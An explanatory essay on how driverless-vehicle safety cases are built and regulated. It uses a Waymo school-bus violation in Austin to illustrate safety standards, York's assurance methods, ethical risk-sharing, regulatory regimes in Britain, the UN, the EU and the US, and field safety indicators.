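In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote agent wrongly answered that the bus's signals weren't active. Waymo had already installed its software fix across the fleet.

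The incident directly contradicts the claim about remote assistance. It also counts against the design decision to let one person's answer release the vehicle.

The planning claim still partly holds. The vehicle had stopped correctly, so the incident is not evidence that the repaired fault had returned. But the planner moved the vehicle off after receiving bad advice, so its rule for moving off needs to specify what information is good enough to establish that the signals have ended.

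Perception is harder to judge. The vehicle asked whether the signals were active, which suggests that its recognition was uncertain, but the designers may have wanted it to ask in that situation. Engineers would need to know how often vehicles ask about buses with clearly visible signals before deciding whether the published or internal miss rates still support the claim.

The violation strengthens the claim about field monitoring if the company's own review flagged it promptly. If the company learned about it from the school district, the claim is weaker, and engineers should look for other violations that the review missed.

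The evidence about the brakes is unaffected, but the argument that the fix had solved the problem is weakened, because it depended on the planner's bad prediction being the only important cause.

### What the standards cover

Several standards guide this work, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Standard | Edition | Subject | School-bus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | A camera fails as the vehicle approaches |
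| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards with no fault present | Low sun hides the flashing lights |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The complete safety argument | The case overlooks a remote agent's mistake |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI components | The training data contains few buses seen from the front |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design and testing of a whole ADS | Tests omit school pick-up times |
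| ISO 39003 | First, 2023 | Ethical considerations | Designers must weigh delay against danger to children |

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. In a driverless taxi nobody can take the wheel, so designers can't rely on a driver to reduce the rating. Under ISO 21448, engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones.

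The boundary between the two standards can be unclear. An engineer could call the flaw behind Waymo's school-bus recall a software fault or an incomplete specification. The choice matters less if the company treats both standards as parts of one argument, as UL 4600 encourages. UL 4600 gives developers a long list of matters to address and calls for independent assessment of the result, but it doesn't prescribe a specific test or an acceptable crash rate.

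ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that learn from data, including how developers choose and check that data. ISO/TS 5083 combines this work into guidance for a complete automated driving system. Neither specifies how a company should share risk between a passenger and a cyclist. ISO 39003 addresses ethics directly, but it only gives guidance on what to consider and leaves the decision to others. A company could therefore follow it conscientiously and still choose a policy that many cyclists would reject.

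### York's methods for learned software

The University of York has developed two methods that supply much of the reasoning needed to get from a standard to a finished safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single machine-learned component, while SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system.

To apply AMLAS to stop-arm recognition, engineers would begin with what the vehicle needs to do, such as recognise an extended arm from 40 metres. They turn this into measurable requirements, perhaps a maximum miss rate in low sun. They then have to justify the training data. A million images of parked yellow buses would be a poor choice if few showed an extended arm. After training the network, engineers verify it on separate data and check that it still performs well in the vehicle. Each stage contributes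 claims and evidence to the safety case.

AMLAS can't make a component safe if the component's requirement was wrong. SACE starts earlier, by identifying where the vehicle will operate and what could become hazardous there. Engineers then define how the vehicle should stay safe and trace that through its design, its possible failures and its behaviour outside its operational design domain. A careful analysis at this level should reveal that "get out of a bus's way" and "stay stopped for a school bus" can conflict.

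Software updates make both methods laborious to follow properly. Lee and colleagues note that in traditional engineering, the safety justification stays largely stable until the next design change. An automated fleet may receive several releases a year, and a small change in one network can alter what every later component does. Repeating every test would be slow, but reusing old results requires an argument that the change couldn't have affected them.

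### Tracing an ethical choice

Menon and Alexander apply the same discipline to ethics. They distinguish engineers' professional conduct from the ethics built into the vehicle's behaviour. An honest, careful engineer might still build a planner that gives a passenger's convenience too much weight.

Their ethics assurance case requires developers to define the ethical principles, preserve the principles' intent when turning them into technical requirements, show that the vehicle meets those requirements, and watch for later behaviour that conflicts with them. Such a case for the school street might look like this.

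| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical principle | Saving a passenger a few seconds doesn't justify seriously endangering a child |
| Acceptable trade | A slightly higher risk of a minor rear-end crash, in return for less danger to children |
| Design requirement | Drive no faster than 15 mph beside cars queuing at drop-off time |
| Evidence | Closed-loop tests with hidden children, and speeds from real school streets |
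| Monitoring | A check after every update that vehicles still slow down |

Menon and Alexander use the term "risk profile" for a statement of which trades in risk are acceptable. Suppose a planner exposes a cyclist to a risk of 12 in a million and a passenger to a risk of 4 in a million. Under one profile, fairness in improvement, the planner tries to reduce both risks by the same amount, for example to 9 and 1. Under another, fairness in outcome, it tries to make them equal, for example at 5 each. The second is better for the cyclist but raises the passenger's risk from 4 to 5, so an engineer needs a more specific instruction than "treat people fairly".

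British law requires developers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Several designs may meet that test while distributing the remaining risk differently. Menon and Alexander argue that developers should tell the public how their design distributes it, including whether a vehicle puts its passengers ahead of pedestrians.

The method can expose a bad ethical choice without preventing it. A company could choose a selfish principle and trace it correctly into the software. Menon and Alexander partly guard against this by requiring the principle to fit the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the vehicle drives, but someone still has to interpret those norms. They also left testing the method on a working system to future research, so its main support is the quality of its reasoning.

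An earlier version of Menon and Alexander's paper contains an argument for requiring autonomous vehicles to perform better than human drivers. A driver in a sudden emergency has almost no time to think, whereas designers decide months ahead and so should achieve measurably better results. The argument is convincing for foreseeable choices, such as the speed outside a school, but less so for situations nobody anticipated.

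### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before deployment. Afterwards, Waymo monitors whether its vehicles meet the measures on which the approval was based. The company published a fuller account of its safety case in 2023, organised around hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service.

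Waymo followed this in 2025 with guidelines that set twelve criteria for approving a software release, covering matters such as predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, interactions with vulnerable road users and safety in the field. Collision avoidance against the attentive-driver model is therefore only one part of the decision, and a release that avoided every collision could still fail for breaking traffic laws.

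This is close to the structure that UL 4600 and York's methods encourage. But the release that introduced the school-bus fault in August 2025 still reached the road, so having a criterion for traffic rules didn't guarantee that it included the right test.

Waymo has published its criteria but not its completed safety case. Outsiders can therefore judge whether it considers the right subjects, but they can't check most of the results or the exact thresholds that a release had to meet. They also can't settle ethical questions from the criteria alone. A criterion for vulnerable road users should discourage dangerous passes, but it doesn't specify how much risk the planner may shift from a passenger to a cyclist.

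### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally before the government authorises it as self-driving. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. The Act requires the principles to be written with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

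The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, adapting to conditions and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The taxi that passes the school at a legal 25 mph would obey the speed limit but could still fail the principle of responding to hazards proactively.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, but the phrase is otherwise vague. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Participants in the British government's workshops described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely in terms of crash statistics.

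The draft contains no numerical target. The government reasonably argues that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. If careful drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a pilot fleet with the same crash rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

Behaviour is easier to test before launch, but the government also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be just as safe overall. That assumption may be wrong, because a vehicle that passes every behavioural test may still make blunders that human drivers don't.

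Britain's draft goes further on ethical choices than most rules do. Its sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that cut total deaths but raised pedestrian deaths by half would probably fail this principle, even though it would meet the Act's aim of making the roads safer overall. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so people could reasonably disagree about whether a much smaller increase would also fail.

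The government left explainability out of the principles, reasoning that other parts of the regulatory system should deal with it. That is defensible for a test of driving, but investigators will still need a way to find out why a vehicle drove badly.

The principles may influence whether a regulator investigates an incident and what penalty it imposes, but they aren't final. The consultation closed in September 2026, and Lightwood told Parliament that the government would submit them for approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The industry body ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

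### The UN regulation and EU approval

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it, mainly those where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into their own law.

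The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties do so, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

Both versions use a standard similar to Britain's. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer submits a safety case and evidence that it manages safety properly, and an approval authority or designated assessor reviews them. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

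These rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than traditional vehicle standards do, according to the minutes of a March meeting indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks regulatory documents. This approach suits automated driving because no fixed set of tests could include every street, but it also gives assessors considerable discretion. According to a British paper in the same index, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them, which could lead two authorities to judge the same vehicle differently.

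The careful-driver standard settles few ethical choices because careful drivers disagree about them. For example, they differ on how far to move into the oncoming lane to protect a cyclist, and the standard doesn't specify whose judgment the vehicle should follow.

The EU adopted its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first limiting them to small production runs. Their one explicit ethical requirement applies when a vehicle can't avoid endangering somebody. The vehicle must not choose between people by personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside. The rules give much less guidance on how to share small risks in ordinary traffic. The EU will probably add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after the regulation is adopted, according to Inside Global Tech.

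### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal agency has to approve how a vehicle drives before launch, although some states require permits. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force.

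NHTSA can act once it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A recall can reach every vehicle with the same software, but only after the public has been exposed to the fault. Another weakness, shown by the Austin school-bus cases, is that a company can finish the remedy before it files the recall, and the regulator may need many more months to establish whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary of the agency's plans. NHTSA will accept comments until at least July 2027. Voluntary guidance may improve a responsible company's work, but it gives NHTSA no new power over a company that ignores it.

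| System | Main test | Position in December 2026 | Ethical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Careful and competent human drivers | Act passed, safety principles in draft | Draft bars a disproportionate increase in risk to any group |
| UN Regulation 185 | Competent and careful human driver | Open to objections until about the end of January 2027 | The driver comparison doesn't settle how to share risk |
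| EU | Approval before sale | 2022 rules in force, UN regulation expected to follow | Bars choosing by personal characteristics or putting occupants first |
| United States | Self-certification, then recall for defects | No federal ADS safety rule, guidance under revision | No specific federal test |

The British and UN systems are better designed to find a weak argument before anyone gets hurt. The American system let Waymo build up the mileage that now makes its good safety record convincing, and a slow approval process might have delayed those benefits. That drawback of prior approval doesn't justify letting a company withhold its safety case once it has thousands of vehicles on the road.

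### Confirmation bias and independent review

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the vehicle is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and may explain away contrary evidence. The best-known warning is the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

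A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same mistake. Its fleet data may justify confidence in ordinary driving, but not in a school-bus rule that engineers changed last week.

One remedy is to have a separate team try to prove the claim false. For the school bus, that team could look for stop arms that cameras miss, send agents ambiguous images and search for driving rules that conflict with waiting. Writing down doubts also helps if reviewers reward people for finding them. People will soon record fewer doubts if each one delays a launch and counts against the person who raised it.

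Outside assessors have less reason to favour the company, though a company that chooses and pays its assessor still has some influence. Assessors need access to failed tests and raw records, because a company that shares only successful results can make an unsafe vehicle look safe. The UN approach is stronger because an authority or designated assessor reviews the case and can audit whether the manufacturer considered reasonably foreseeable situations.

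However, even an independent assessor may approve a well-written document with a bad argument if they don't understand the planner. End-to-end systems are harder to understand. In a paper indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned regulators that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions and make it difficult to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that regulators consider whether these systems need separate requirements.

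### Secret evidence and convenient thresholds

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a safety case private, since video may identify children and detailed software designs have commercial value. Neither reason justifies withholding how many stopped buses the fleet encountered or how often it passed them. A public summary could give the claims, thresholds, results and known doubts, while the regulator sees the rest.

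Companies can also be secretive with each other. Regulators are considering whether a supplier could get an automated driving system approved separately from the vehicle. Another British paper in the index warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, a vehicle maker can't make a sound argument about remote assistance if its software supplier won't disclose when the system sends a request for help.

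The choice of threshold may matter more than access to the evidence. A company that averages one violation in 4,000 encounters could set its limit at one in 1,000 and report a comfortable pass. Developers argue that they know their systems best and that regulators lack the data to set hundreds of limits. That is a reason to let companies propose thresholds, but not to let them approve their own. Companies would be much less tempted to set lenient limits if they had to choose them before seeing the results and explain them to an assessor.

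Regulators haven't settled what counts as an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal from SAE International under which a performance problem would count only if analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. Minor errors would therefore not count automatically. But if assessors considered only injuries, a vehicle could pass hundreds of stopped school buses before they judged the risk unreasonable.

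### Safety performance indicators

A safety case is a prediction about future driving, so it should change when that prediction is wrong. Safety performance indicators are measurements used to check particular claims in the case. If an indicator crosses its limit, engineers have to reconsider the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

For the school bus, useful indicators would include how often vehicles move while the signals are active, how often they ask for help and how often a later review finds that the agent was wrong. Suppose the fleet meets 500 stopped buses a week and the safety case claims no more than one violation in 10,000 encounters. At that rate, the company should expect a violation about every 20 weeks, and two or more in only about 0.12% of weeks. Two violations in one week would therefore put the claim in serious doubt, whereas supporting it would take 60 weeks without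 a violation.

Some important quantities can't be measured directly while a vehicle is driving. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that misses a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The vehicle can't count pedestrians it hasn't detected, so engineers may have to monitor substitutes such as weather, speed, time of day and disagreement between networks, which can reveal conditions in which misses are more likely.

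Near misses are another possible substitute for crashes. The European Commission tested simple indicators on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that researchers could use it to tell which of a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving was more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

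That is useful for finding vehicles that follow too closely, but it would not detect a vehicle illegally passing a school bus on an otherwise empty road. The recordings also come from human drivers, who may drive dangerously in different ways than software does. Companies therefore need indicators for specific claims as well as general measures of near misses.

An indicator is of little use if its results cannot affect the approval. The European Commission has proposed linking findings from vehicles in service to corrective action and a review of the approval, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry. Under this proposal, a violation after the fix in the school-bus case would reopen the claim about remote assistance, and the company would have to justify letting its vehicles keep driving near stopped buses in the meantime.
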